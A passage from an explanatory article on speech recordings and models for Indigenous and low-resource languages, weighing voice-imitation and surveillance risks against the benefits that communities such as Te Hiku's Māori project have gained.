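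Voice imitation is a newer danger. In 2024 OpenAI said that one of its models could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. Meta planned to record each Omnilingual speaker for an hour, and published the recordings. The seven minutes that the average Te Hiku volunteer read would also be more than enough. A fraudster could use an imitated voice to ask a relative for money, and in a language with few synthetic voices people may be less suspicious of such a call.

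Recordings and models carry different risks, which is a good reason to treat them separately. A recogniser turns sound into text, so it is of little use for imitating anyone's voice. A developer could publish the model and keep the recordings private, which would protect speakers from imitation but not from surveillance, since surveillance needs only the model. Publishing the recordings exposes speakers to both, because anyone can use them to train a recogniser.

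### What communities have got back

Te Hiku has the most concrete results. Its tools transcribe Māori recordings, and its Rongo app, released in 2022, lets learners practise pronunciation in private. Another app brings the tribal radio stations together while each station controls its own material. The project has also created skilled jobs, and nine of the 11 people working on it in 2024 were Indigenous. Te Hiku's real aim is for people to speak more Māori, but these results don't show whether its work has had that effect, which would be very hard to measure.

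Elsewhere, the documented benefits are mostly wages for speakers and transcribers, plus files and models that anyone can download. These benefits are real, but a published model helps a village only if somebody turns it into a service that works there. Few speech projects publish results for Bird's tests, such as the share of the money that goes to local people, though these would be easy to report.

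Benefits also have to outlast the first grant. When Keegan, a Māori researcher, wanted to put a synthetic Māori voice online, a company in Wellington donated a year of hosting and computing power, according to Telkom University. A community that wants to run its own recogniser has to pay for hosting and computing power every year, or rely on a company that can change its terms.
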